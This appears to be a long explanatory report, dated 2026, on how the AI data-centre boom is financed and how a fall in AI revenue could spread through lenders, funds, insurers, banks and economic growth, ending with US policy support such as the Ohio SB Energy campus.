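Suppose a buyer borrows $80 to buy a $100 chip and repays the loan in five yearly payments of $16. The chip loses 35% of its remaining value each year. Leaving out interest, the loan balance and the chip's value at the end of each year are as follows.

| Year | Still owed | Value of the chip | Surplus or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $64 | $65 | $1 |
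| 2 | $48 | $42 | −$6 |
| 3 | $32 | $27 | −$5 |
| 4 | $16 | $18 | $2 |
| 5 | $0 | $12 | $12 |

If the customer stops paying after two years and the borrower has no other money, the lender sells the chip for $42 and takes a painful but bearable loss of $6, an eighth of what it is owed. If the chip instead loses half its value each year, it is worth $25 after two years and the lender loses $23, almost half of the remaining debt. The chip's resale value covers the remaining debt throughout the loan only if it falls by no more than about 31% a year.

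The size of the loan matters just as much. A $70 loan on the same terms would leave a gap of less than $1 at worst. A $90 loan would leave a gap of about $12 after two years, and it is closer to the share of the project's cost that CoreWeave plans to borrow against its Meta contract.

A customer contract covers the gap if it lasts as long as the loan and the customer keeps paying. As SemiAnalysis explains, neoclouds match the length of their debt to their long contracts with AI labs, so the lender has little reason to worry about rental prices while the contract runs. But a lab is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, which is also when chips would be cheap.

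### How strong demand is now

Demand has grown much faster than most forecasters expected. The writer Benjamin Todd, who scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, counted $100 billion of combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July. Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected the combined figure to be $90 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $30 billion in about three months in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis.

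OpenAI's prospects look less certain. Fortune reported in December 2026 that its revenue growth rate was stagnating. Taken literally, that means revenue is still rising, but no faster than before. This pace may not be enough for OpenAI, which has signed contracts that assume much larger revenue in a few years. Its suppliers have borrowed and built on the basis of those contracts.

Microsoft's results give a view of demand beyond the labs. PYMNTS reports that revenue at Azure, its cloud business, passed $100 billion for the first time in the year to June 2026, and that customers were paying for more than 30 million seats of its Copilot assistant. England's National Health Service is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial in which, according to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, it saved them an average of 43 minutes a day. Cloud growth sped up again in the following quarter,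 as did spending (Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

Revenue from paid use is still small compared with the cost of serving it. At Copilot's launch price of $30 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, while Microsoft's capital expenditure was $41 billion in a single quarter. Azure's revenue is larger, but it includes ordinary cloud services and payments from OpenAI. *AI's payback math* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon's second-quarter results beat expectations by a wide margin, but its free cash flow over twelve months turned negative for the first time since 2023.

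Rents and sold-out capacity are better evidence of demand than the order backlogs, which come largely from the same two labs. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open by August or September. But some of those customers were AI labs spending investors' money, and renters who fear a shortage may hold on to chips they don't need yet. SemiAnalysis saw renters refusing to give up capacity even after prices rose.

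### How much revenue the spending requires

A rough calculation shows what a one-gigawatt campus has to earn. It assumes the owner needs an 8% return, the building and power equipment last 20 years, electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the campus runs at full power. The figure for staff and repairs is a guess.

| Yearly cost of one gigawatt | Computers last six years | Computers last four years |
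|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $6.1 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Building and power equipment | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Staff, repairs and other costs | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Total | $8.5 billion | $10.9 billion |

Such a campus would hold about 421,000 of Nvidia's current chips. For the campus to bring in $8.5 billion a year, each chip must rent for about $2.30 an hour if customers use it all the time, or $2.90 if they use it 80% of the time. A four-year-old H100 rents for $2.74 an hour, and a current chip does far more work. At autumn 2026 prices, a campus that opens on time and finds customers should comfortably cover its costs.

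It is harder to tell whether prices will hold once all the companies have built their data centers. If the hyperscalers' $800 billion of spending in 2026 all went into campuses like this one, those campuses would need about $166 billion of new revenue every year, and spending in 2027 would add to that. The 183 GW that Van Nieuwerburgh expects by 2032 would need almost $1.6 trillion a year.

AI labs would not have to pay for all of it, because advertising and ordinary cloud customers also use the chips. Suppose the labs rent half and spend 58% of their revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. They would need about $1.3 trillion of revenue in 2032, or 13 times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026. Their revenue would have to grow about 54% a year for six years. Both labs have grown faster, but from a much smaller base. Revenue of $1.3 trillion would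 equal about 3% of American GDP, assuming the economy grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, though many of the labs' customers are abroad.

Cheaper chips would lower these costs, which assume today's prices, but would also reduce the value of chips that companies have already bought with borrowed money. If rents fell, few owners would shut down, because running an existing campus costs only about 30 cents per chip-hour, so an owner loses less by renting at $1 than by closing. A glut could therefore push rents well below the $2.30 that covers the debt and keep them there until the chips wear out.

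More efficient models could make a glut more or less likely. Suppose a new model needs half as much computing to answer a question, and the price of an answer also falls by half. If people then ask two and a half times as many questions, total demand for computing rises by 25%. If they ask only one and a half times as many, it falls by 25%. Chip owners gain only if the lower price more than doubles use.

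So far, AI use has grown faster than efficiency. SemiAnalysis says rents rose partly because cheap open-weight models brought in new users. It also thinks demand currently responds little to price, since AI tools return perhaps five to ten times what they cost. That explains why owners could raise rents, but if customers would use about the same amount of AI at any price, a more efficient model would reduce the number of chips needed. Growth would then have to come from AI doing new kinds of work, such as long tasks done by agents, and not from lower prices alone.

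### What earlier booms left behind

Optimists often argue that even if investors lose their money, a failed boom leaves useful infrastructure, as the railways did. The historian Liaquat Ahamed (Fortune, 2026) expects AI infrastructure spending of $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, and says similar numbers in the past "did not end well". The GDP shares below are Van Nieuwerburgh's averages for the United States.

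| Boom | Investment per year, share of GDP | Investors' losses | What stayed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals, 1820s–1840s | Below the AI projection | Eight states and the Florida Territory defaulted in the early 1840s, partly on canal debt | The Erie Canal and some others, though railways took much of the traffic |
| Railways, 1865–1890 | 2.4% | Repeated busts, and bankruptcies covering about a quarter of all track after 1893 | Most of the track |
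| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | Over $2 billion in the collapse of Samuel Insull's utilities in 1932 | Power stations and lines |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | About $2 trillion of stock market value | Much of the fibre, after years of lying idle |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.63% | – | – |

*Financing the AI boom*, the BIS paper from January, put AI investment much lower, at about 1% of American GDP in mid-2025, half the size of the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. The Japanese property and Australian mining booms were more than five times as large relative to their economies. The BIS measured what companies had already built, while Van Nieuwerburgh projects what they will build by 2032, so the boom will set a record only if most of the planned projects go ahead.

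History gives the optimists some support, since trains kept running on the track of bankrupt railways and customers kept their electricity after Insull's companies collapsed. That collapse cost investors nearly $50 billion in today's money, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Such failures also hurt the wider economy. Most of the busts of the late 19th century began with the railways, according to a guest interviewed by the journalist Derek Thompson about the transcontinental railways. The BIS also found little evidence that investment booms raise economic growth over the following five years, even when new technology drives them. Five years may be too short a test, since streaming video and cloud computing filled much of the spare fibre only later.

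Fibre is the most hopeful precedent because so much of it was surplus. *AI Capex in Historical Context* (2026), an unsigned reference page, says that less than 10% of it was in use for years after the crash. The unused fibre could still be used later because it lasts for decades and costs very little to leave in the ground. It also carries far more data when engineers replace the equipment at each end. New owners bought networks from bankrupt companies for a small fraction of what they had cost to build, so they could charge customers less.

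A campus's grid connection, substation and building have some of the same qualities. A new owner could install newer chips, much as telecoms companies put new equipment on old fibre. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, these parts cost $13 billion per gigawatt, about a third of the total. Some of that is for cooling equipment that may not suit the next generation of racks. A remote campus built for training may be too far from users for services that need quick responses, though its power supply could still attract a factory or another data centre.

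The other two-thirds of the money goes into computers, which lose value too quickly to be stored until demand returns. If their value fell by 35% a year through a five-year slump, $28 billion of equipment would be worth about $3 billion at the end, even if it were never used. Chips are useful after a bust only if someone uses them straight away, which could give universities and small companies a few years of very cheap computing.

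However, they might have to wait for owners to sell. Buyers got cheap fibre from bankruptcies, but a hyperscaler with a strong balance sheet can keep its surplus chips for its own products. Princeton CITP points out that railway companies could not see which farms made the most money and would have found it hard to enter farming, so most of the gains from cheaper transport went to others. A cloud company that also sells AI models can compete directly with the customers who rent its computers. Neoclouds are more likely to have to sell, and their lenders would then receive whatever the chips sold for.

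## How losses could spread, and what would absorb them

If neoclouds had to sell their chips cheaply, their lenders would lose money. This would cause a wider crisis only if the lenders passed their losses on. Suppose investors learn that AI will bring in half the revenue they had expected for 2029. Share prices would fall first, then the value of AI debt, and companies would begin to cancel construction. At each step, some factors would increase the losses and others would absorb part of them.

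### Large firms and shared shocks

Economists used to assume that one company's good or bad year hardly affects a national economy, because thousands of such events average out. Xavier Gabaix showed in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011) that they don't average out when a few firms are very large. If each firm's sales are a share s of GDP, and its productivity typically swings by σ independently of the others, then

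typical swing in GDP = σ × √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The expression under the square root is the same sum of squares as in the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, but with each firm's sales measured as a share of GDP instead of a share of a market. Five firms with sales of 2% of GDP each and swings of 15% move GDP by about 0.67%. A hundred firms with sales of 0.1% of GDP each and the same swings move it by only 0.15%, although both groups have total sales of 10% of GDP. Gabaix estimated that events specific to the 100 largest American firms explained about a third of the variation in the country's growth.

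The advantage of having many small firms disappears quickly once their fortunes are linked.

| Correlation between firms | Five firms at 2% of GDP | A hundred firms at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67% | 0.15% |
| 0.5 | 1.16% | 1.07% |
| Complete | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A fire or a failed product at one hyperscaler is close to the top row. A cut in expected AI revenue is closer to the bottom row, because it would hit chipmakers, clouds, labs and neoclouds together. Splitting the hyperscalers into smaller companies would therefore protect the economy against problems at one of them, but would barely protect it against a cut in expected AI revenue.

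The five firms in the example are bigger than most of the real ones. Nvidia's $216 billion of revenue in the year to January 2026 was about 0.7% of American GDP. But the formula covers only production and leaves out debt and forced sales, which can make the final loss much larger than the original one.

### Share prices and household spending

Shares would fall first because their prices depend most on distant profits. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that "everybody's priced to be a winner." Investors expect the largest American companies to grow much faster than most large companies have, according to BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*.

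The stock market is also much larger relative to the economy than it was in the dot-com crash. American shares were worth 132% of GDP in 2001 and 226% at the start of 2026, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). A 20% fall would now wipe out wealth equal to 45% of GDP, whereas the same fall in 2001 would have wiped out 26%. A common estimate is that households eventually spend about three cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. At that rate, spending would fall by about 1.4% of GDP now, compared with 0.8% in 2001.

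That figure is probably too high, because foreigners own some of the shares, and the rich households that own most of the rest can keep spending when prices fall. The full effect would also take a year or two to appear. Pension savers in Europe and Asia would lose money too, because American shares make up about 64% of a widely used index of world markets.

The main buffer is that shares are not debt, so a household whose fund falls by 20% is poorer but doesn't default on anything unless it borrowed to invest.

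Hedge funds often borrow to invest. Suppose a fund has $10 of its own money, borrows $40 and buys $50 of shares. If prices fall by 10%, its shares are worth $45, and only $5 of that is its own money. To return to its original ratio of debt to its own money, it has to sell $20 of shares, almost half of what it holds, and repay debt with the proceeds. If many funds do this at once, prices fall further. A fund may also sell whatever is easiest to sell, so losses on Nvidia shares can push down the price of government bonds.

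### Bond funds and private credit

Investors who mark down AI shares would probably reassess AI bonds too. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England, in its November report, estimated that hyperscalers' AI-related bonds would make up about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds sold in 2026. With chipmakers and data centre operators included, the sector was borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including Britain's. A bond fund that tracks the market therefore holds a good deal of AI debt, regardless of its manager's view of AI.

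Prices of these bonds can fall without any borrower missing a payment. An insurer that holds a bond to maturity can ignore the fall, but a fund whose investors want their money back may have to sell. Long maturities help protect the hyperscalers, since a company that borrowed for ten years in 2025 doesn't have to refinance that debt in 2027 if investors are frightened then. Neoclouds and developers lack this protection because they still have to borrow to finish their projects.

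Private credit funds hold riskier loans. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees found in *Financing the AI boom* that loans to AI-related companies had grown from less than 1% of private credit to almost 8%, or more than $200 billion. If a fifth of those loans defaulted and lenders recovered half the money, they would lose about $20 billion, less than 1% of all private credit.

Private credit funds differ widely in their exposure to AI. Only about 20% of them lend to AI-related companies, and such loans make up about 5% of the average fund's lending. If that average includes funds with no AI loans, the funds that do lend to AI-related companies have, on average, about a quarter of their lending there. AI loans are also almost twice as large as other private loans, at $169 million against $90 million, so a single default does more damage.

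The interest margin on AI loans averaged 6.2 percentage points, only slightly above the 6.1 for other sectors. Aldasoro and colleagues see a conflict between these margins and share prices, which imply exceptional future profits. In their view, either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. The margins and share prices could both be reasonable, since a company can have a small chance of enormous profits and an ordinary chance of default. But a margin set for unrelated defaults is too low if the AI borrowers would all default together.

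Most private credit funds lock up investors' money for years, which protects the funds against a run. Funds sold to ordinary savers are less protected. The BIS reported in June that these funds had faced mounting withdrawal requests and some had sold assets to pay investors, although their contracts allowed them to refuse. Refusing would have protected the remaining investors from a forced sale, but it might have frightened people with money in similar funds.

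Private lenders also have a partial hedge in their loans to software firms. Business development companies have lent these firms about $115 billion, a fifth of all their lending, according to *AI disruption in private credit* (2026). The firms are in danger if AI succeeds and replaces their products. If AI disappoints, some software loans become safer while data-centre loans become riskier. The hedge is weaker in a general panic, when lenders may be reluctant to refinance either kind of borrower.

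### Insurers, pension funds and banks

Private credit funds get much of their money from insurers and pension funds. In its May 2026 review, the European Central Bank (ECB) examined how a severe shock to global private credit markets would affect euro area institutions. Direct losses would be "limited", but wider spillovers would be larger, particularly for insurers and pension funds, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

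Direct losses would be small because insurers, pension funds and banks hold little private credit. According to ECB figures reported by Asia Insurance Post, it makes up 2.3% of insurers' total assets, 1.4% of pension funds' and 0.2% of banks'. If all private credit, in AI and elsewhere, lost a fifth of its value, insurers would lose just under 0.5% of their assets. For an insurer with capital equal to 8% of its assets, that would be about 6% of its capital. But a few large institutions hold most of the insurers' exposure. An insurer with the same capital ratio but 10% of its assets in private credit would lose a quarter of its capital, and might have to sell other investments to restore it.

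Banks are mainly exposed through the credit lines they provide to special-purpose vehicles and private credit funds. Suppose a bank has promised $10 billion and borrowers are using $3 billion. When other lenders withdraw, the borrowers increase their use to $8 billion, and the bank has to find another $5 billion at short notice. If a tenth of the borrowers then default and the bank recovers half of what they owe, it loses $400 million. The bank's immediate problem is therefore finding the cash, which it may do by lending less to everyone else. Small and medium-sized companies would suffer most, because they can't easily sell bonds instead.

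Banks are well prepared for such a shock. The ECB found in November that euro area banks had ample liquid assets and plenty of capital above the required minimum, and that a fall in AI assets would not directly cause them material harm. It was concerned about their strong links with funds and insurers. In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee kept a capital buffer at 2%, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). The committee can release this buffer in a downturn. For a bank with £500 billion of loans and other assets, weighted by risk, the release would free £10 billion of capital to absorb losses without cutting lending.

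The committee also kept a 13% capital benchmark for major banks but planned to lower some of the capital floors beneath it, as Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports. British banks have come through recent shocks well, which gives some support for lower floors. But the plan came in the same month that the committee warned that several shocks were more likely to arrive together, which is when banks would need the capital.

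### Cancelled construction and economic growth

Construction companies would lose business if hyperscalers cut their orders. The BIS points out that the contractors who design and build data centres have comparatively weak balance sheets. Delaying a campus by a year costs a hyperscaler little, but a contractor that has already hired workers and ordered transformers may not survive it.

Competition may have made the eventual cut in spending larger. BIS economists modelled the boom as a contest in which each company spends heavily because it expects only a few winners. Total spending then rises until the sector as a whole gains little from it. In their pessimistic case, where AI raises productivity by half as much as hoped and lenders withdraw some of their money, the sector's revenue may not cover its investment and debt payments.

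Long contracts slow the spread of losses. A hyperscaler that has promised to buy chips and rent buildings for years has to keep paying, which gives its suppliers time to adjust. The hyperscaler bears more of the loss, which is better for the rest of the economy as long as the hyperscaler has the cash to cover it.

A large part of any cut in AI investment would fall on other countries. Suppose hyperscalers reduced their $800 billion of annual spending by a quarter and made the whole cut in the United States. Spending would fall by $200 billion, or about 0.6% of American GDP. But two-thirds of a data-center campus's cost is computing equipment, much of it imported. Buildings and power equipment would account for only about a third of the cut, or 0.2% of GDP. Asian exporters of chips and servers would lose much of the rest.

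Estimates of how much American growth depends on AI vary widely.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 percentage points a year | Three years after 2022 | Data centres and chip factories (Aldasoro and colleagues) |
| About 1 percentage point | 2025 | AI-related investment (BIS annual report) |
| Almost half of growth | Recent quarters up to late 2025 | All business spending on information technology, including software (Aldasoro and colleagues) |
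| Essentially all growth | Fourth quarter of 2025 | AI infrastructure (Van Nieuwerburgh) |

Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is the most alarming, but it partly reflects an unusual quarter. American growth in that quarter was at an annual rate of only 0.5%, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026), because a government shutdown had cut public spending. When growth is that low, a single fast-growing industry can account for all of it. Imports also inflate some of the estimates. A range of 0.4 to 1 percentage point a year is a better guide to how much growth the economy would lose if AI investment merely stopped rising. The loss would be greater if investment fell.

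Official bodies have published few models of an AI downturn. In one from the IMF, AI shares fall moderately and borrowing becomes harder, which lowers global growth by 0.4 percentage points. In October 2026 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.4% in 2027, so a similar shock would leave growth of about 3%, a slowdown rather than a recession. The IMF also described a favourable case, in which AI starts to deliver its promised productivity gains and adds 0.3% to global activity in 2026.

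The rough figures above for a 20% fall in all American shares and a 25% cut in construction add up to between 1.6% and 2% of American GDP, spread over perhaps two years. This shock is much harsher than the IMF's, but the figures don't include any failure of lenders.

Aldasoro and colleagues found that growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average in the year after earlier investment booms ended. The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3% in 2027, so a slowdown of about that size would still leave growth a little over 1%. The worst slowdown in their sample followed the dot-com boom, although several other booms were much larger relative to GDP. The size of the investment is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and the fall in share prices may matter more.

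Central banks would normally cushion a downturn by cutting interest rates, but inflation left them less room to do so in late 2026. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the IMF expected global inflation of 4.7% for the year, largely because war in the Middle East had raised oil prices. Kurtenbach also reports that the AI boom was offsetting some of the damage from high energy prices. If the boom ended, the economy would lose that support while still facing those prices.

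A collapse in AI spending would, however, itself create some room for lower interest rates. The Bank of England thinks the sector's borrowing may be pushing up rates around the world. If the sector borrowed and bought less, governments, households and other companies could borrow more cheaply, and chips and electrical equipment would be easier to get. These gains would come slowly, and frightened lenders might not pass on lower rates.

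### How official assessments changed

Official bodies became more worried as the AI sector borrowed much more. In October 2025, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought the AI boom might end in a bust but probably not in a systemic crisis, according to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*. AI companies were still paying for most of their investment with cash at that time, whereas the American property bubble of 2008 had rested on heavy borrowing that brought down large banks.

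| Date | Source | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | *Financing the AI boom* (BIS Bulletin 120) | Risks to growth and financial stability "appear moderate" |
| June 2026 | BIS annual report | A repricing of credit could be as disruptive as in 2008 or March 2020 |
| October 2026 | Eren (BIS Bulletin 140) | A rising share of investment depends on long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet deals |
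| October 2026 | IMF officials, in Kurtenbach | A fall in AI shares is one of several risks, along with rising bond yields and cyberattacks |
| November 2026 | Federal Reserve | Large commitments, with riskier debt often held outside banks |
| November 2026 | ECB | Banks have little direct exposure but strong links to weaker funds and insurers |
| November 2026 | Bank of England | AI finance is deepening links, but spillovers have been limited and the UK system resilient |

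The BIS cites 2008 as one of the rare occasions when shares and corporate bonds fell sharply together. That crisis caused years of weak growth. The other occasion was March 2020, when investors rushed to sell assets for cash at the start of the pandemic and central banks calmed the markets within weeks. The BIS thinks an AI bust could freeze corporate lending in a similar way, but it did not estimate how likely that is or say which precedent a bust would follow.

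The BIS and the Bank of England differ in large part because the BIS described what a large shock could do, while the Bank of England described how the British system had coped with the shocks of 2026. Both institutions say the danger has moved from banks, which regulators watch closely, to funds and insurers, whose positions are harder to see. Universal Asset Owners' *BIS paper says off-balance-sheet AI debt concentrates risk on a few hyperscalers* adds that, according to Eren, many separately rated debts depend on leases from the same few companies.

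Some risks may take longer to appear. In *Beyond Valuations*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City argues that the risks go beyond overpriced assets and may include lasting structural changes in finance. Pension funds and insurers could remain dependent on a few technology companies for decades, even if share prices fell and recovered.

Van Nieuwerburgh cautions that it is too early to compare the AI buildout with earlier credit booms. Much of the debt is only a year or two old, and many of the buildings it paid for are unfinished, so there is hardly any record of defaults to compare. Mortgage lending also looked sound in 2006 based on its defaults, so the absence of losses so far is weak evidence that the AI debt is safe.

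### What the markets of 2026 tested

World share prices fell by 9% between late February and the end of March 2026, after war began in Iran, compared with 19% after the American tariff announcements of 2025. Corporate bond spreads rose and then fell back to levels that were low by historical standards, and markets kept working. But this shock came from oil, whereas an AI bust would remove the confidence in AI spending that the BIS thinks helped bring investors back so quickly.

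A closer test came in November, when companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, though prices later partly recovered. The loss equalled between 5% and 6% of the value of all American shares. If it had lasted, households might have cut their spending by about $120 billion, or 0.4% of GDP. Hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their borrowing, as the Bank of England had feared, but other markets were largely unaffected. Trading in British government bonds remained normal, and Anthropic was able to sell shares to the public in the same month.

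The Bank of England also saw hedge funds amplify a fall in French government bonds that had more to do with French politics than with AI. Two separate markets showed the same weakness in the same half-year, though the selling did not spread far in either case. The Bank warned that a more severe fall in shares could force investors to sell government bonds as well, which would raise governments' borrowing costs just when they might want to support their economies.

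Credit markets faced smaller tests, and lenders still distinguished between strong and weak claims, which they usually stop doing in a panic. The loans tied to Oracle's Jupiter campus lost about a tenth of their value in September, while CoreWeave could still plan a loan secured by a Meta contract at less than half the yield of its unsecured bonds.

These episodes are good evidence that the system can absorb a fall of several percent in share prices and trouble at one project, but very little evidence about how it would handle a default. In 2026, no large AI lab missed its payments, no guarantor had to pay for a half-empty campus, lenders did not have to sell a large number of chips at once, and the strongest borrowers never lost access to the bond market. A fall in expected AI revenue that lasted for a year could make all four of these things happen together.

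### Stress tests and limits on lending

In an ordinary stress test, regulators have each bank calculate its losses in an imaginary recession and show that it would have enough capital left. This can miss how institutions affect each other. Suppose ten funds each plan to raise cash by selling $2 billion of bonds, in a market that can absorb $5 billion a week. Each plan works if the other funds don't sell. If all ten sell, the market needs four weeks to absorb the $20 billion, and the price may collapse in the first week.

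The Bank of England's system-wide exercises examine how banks, funds and insurers would affect each other in the same crisis. The current exercise, its second, covers private markets and should finish in 2027. The scenario is a deep global recession after a supply and geopolitical shock, and includes a fall in AI valuations and a setback to AI development, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank is considering AI turmoil for the next exercise but has not decided.

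A stress-test scenario for AI would be more useful if it began with a missed payment than with a fall in share prices. If one lab stopped paying, cloud companies would lose revenue, landlords would lose rent and guarantors would have to pay, all in the same quarter. Testers could then see which insurers and funds own debt that depends on that lab. They would need the contracts behind each special-purpose vehicle, which many lenders outside the banking system don't publish. Officials also worry that AI agents used in trading might react to such news by selling at the same time, which a test based on human managers' answers could miss.

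Lending limits reduce risk more directly than stress tests, which help only if someone acts on the results. International rules generally stop a bank from lending more than 25% of its core capital to one borrower or a group of connected borrowers. Suppose a bank with $100 billion of core capital lends $6 billion to each of five special-purpose vehicles, and all five rent their buildings to the same company. Each loan is far below the $25 billion limit, but the bank has $30 billion at risk if the tenant fails. Banks are supposed to consider whether borrowers are connected when one gets at least half its income from the other, so a careful supervisor should group these vehicles with their tenant.

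A bank has more difficulty applying the limit when it lends to a private credit fund that lends to the project, because it may not know which tenants the fund depends on. Insurers in many countries have their own concentration rules. Private credit funds are mostly bound only by their promises to investors, which often limit the share of money in one loan but not the share that depends on one tenant.

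Stricter limits for banks alone could make this worse by pushing more loans to the funds. They would also raise the cost of building data centres, because lenders most want to finance projects leased to the few tenants with excellent credit. A cheaper first step would be to make every large lender add up its exposure by tenant and guarantor and report the total to its supervisor. A pension fund that found it held investments dependent on Meta's rent through five different managers could then decide whether its total exposure was too large.

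## How government policy supports and steers private projects

While financial regulators consider how to limit the risks of AI investment, other parts of government are encouraging the same companies to build more. Some policies raise total investment, while others mostly influence where companies build or who owns and supplies the facilities.

| Policy | American example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
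| Faster tax write-offs | Companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year | More investment, mostly by profitable companies |
| State and local tax exemptions | 15 years without property tax, proposed in Pike County, Ohio | Where companies build |
| Federal land and permits | Energy Department lease at a former uranium plant in Ohio | Where companies build, and how soon |
| Energy loans | $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island | More electricity supply |
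| Tariffs and export rules | 25% tariff on some AI chips, with an exemption for American data centres | Which country gets the chips |
| Government equity stakes | About 10% of Intel, for $8.9 billion | Who owns a supplier |
| Trade-deal investment funds | $550 billion promised by Japan | More investment, in projects the president approves |
| Public purchasing | Pentagon cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion | Which suppliers grow |

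### Faster tax write-offs

Companies normally deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profit over several years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, lets them deduct all of it in the first year. Under the ordinary schedule, the owner of a one-gigawatt campus would deduct a fifth of its $28 billion of computing equipment in the first year, saving $1.2 billion at the 21% federal tax rate. Under the act, the owner saves $5.9 billion in the first year and nothing afterwards. The total saving is the same, so the owner gains only by paying tax later. At an 8% interest rate, the delay is worth about $0.7 billion, or 2.6% of the price of the equipment.

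A 2.6% discount cannot explain much of a boom in which spending grows by 70% a year. The timing of tax payments probably matters more, because several hyperscalers now spend more cash than they bring in. If two-thirds of their $800 billion of spending in 2026 went on equipment in the United States, the write-off would let them postpone up to about $90 billion of tax. But once spending slows, their tax bills will rise because they will have already deducted their older equipment.

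The tax deduction also favours owners that are already profitable. A neocloud with no taxable profit cannot use it immediately, although it can save the deduction for later years or lease chips from a profitable company that passes on part of the benefit.

Chip factories get much more. The same act raised their federal tax credit from 25% to 35% of the investment, so a $10 billion factory that starts construction by the end of 2026 earns a $3.5 billion credit. The credit directly addresses the dependence on Taiwan. But TSMC can claim it too, and its Arizona factories spread production over more places without adding another manufacturer.

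### The Ohio campus

The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, near Piketon in southern Ohio, enriched uranium from the 1950s until 2001. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, planned to build 10 GW of data centres there and 10 GW of new power generation. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion per gigawatt, the data centres and their equipment would cost about $410 billion.

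In August OpenAI (2026) agreed to lease about 8 GW of data center capacity from SB Energy for 20 years, counting only the power that reaches the computers. It will start paying for each part once it is ready, using revenue and money from investors. Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion covers the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW, according to NVIDIA (2026), and the campus will use only Nvidia's computing equipment. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, which SoftBank and OpenAI already partly own, so both the tenant and the chip supplier will be shareholders in the landlord.

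The federal government's most visible contribution is land. The Pike County site was one of 16 that the Energy Department had offered for data centres, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. The department is leasing part of it to an SB Energy affiliate, which has promised to pay for a faster clean-up of the radioactive contamination. SB Energy would pay no property tax on the federal land, according to Forster (2026), *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*. OpenAI expects existing power lines to supply most of the first 800 MW, which would let the campus start operating before SB Energy finishes its own power plant.

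Much of the campus may not be on federal land. Two months after officials held a groundbreaking ceremony at the old plant, SB Energy asked Ohio for permission to build a 10 GW complex on about 1,016 acres of private land nearby. The company told Forster that the 10 GW would be split between federal and private land, but that the layout was not settled. When OpenAI signed its lease, it was unclear whether the first buildings would be on the federal site (Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). The clean-up will continue into the next decade, which may explain why SB Energy wanted other land.

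Political support has not removed the need for permits. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to speed up approvals for large data centres, and the Ohio project was a priority for the Trump administration. Even so, the Army Corps of Engineers' permit fell behind schedule after SB Energy changed the project area to avoid a cultural site. *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026) found that by November the company had cut the private land in its application to less than 500 acres. SB Energy still plans 10 GW in total and said that this application did not include later projects.

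| Part of the project | Announced | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 GW, in up to 17 buildings | Grading starting on a limited area; construction of the first 800 MW due to begin by the end of the year |
| Gas plant | $33.3 billion from Japan for 9.2 GW | A first loan of about $1.9 billion signed in April; first 2 GW due by the end of 2028 |
| Power lines | $4.2 billion, paid by SB Energy | Early permit work on a 50-mile line by May |
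| Lease | About 8 GW to OpenAI for 20 years | Signed, with payments to begin as capacity opens |
| Local payments | About $3–4 billion | Non-binding terms |

Eight months after the ceremony, the campus consisted of a signed lease, a large guarantee and some earthworks. This is not unusual for a project expected to take until 2032, but the announced total doesn't show how much has been built. The gas plant still needs approval from Ohio's power siting board. It would also need 1.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day to run at 90% of capacity, equal to a fifth of Ohio's production in 2024. Susan Tierney, an energy adviser quoted in Gearino's *A massive, Trump-backed power plant may be too big to succeed*, found it hard to imagine the project being finished by January 2029, when Trump leaves office.

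### Japan's money

In a 2025 trade deal, Japan promised $550 billion for American projects, and the United States lowered its tariff on Japanese goods to 15%. The U.S. president chooses the projects. Gearino explains that the two countries share any profits equally until Japan has earned an agreed amount, after which 90% goes to the United States.

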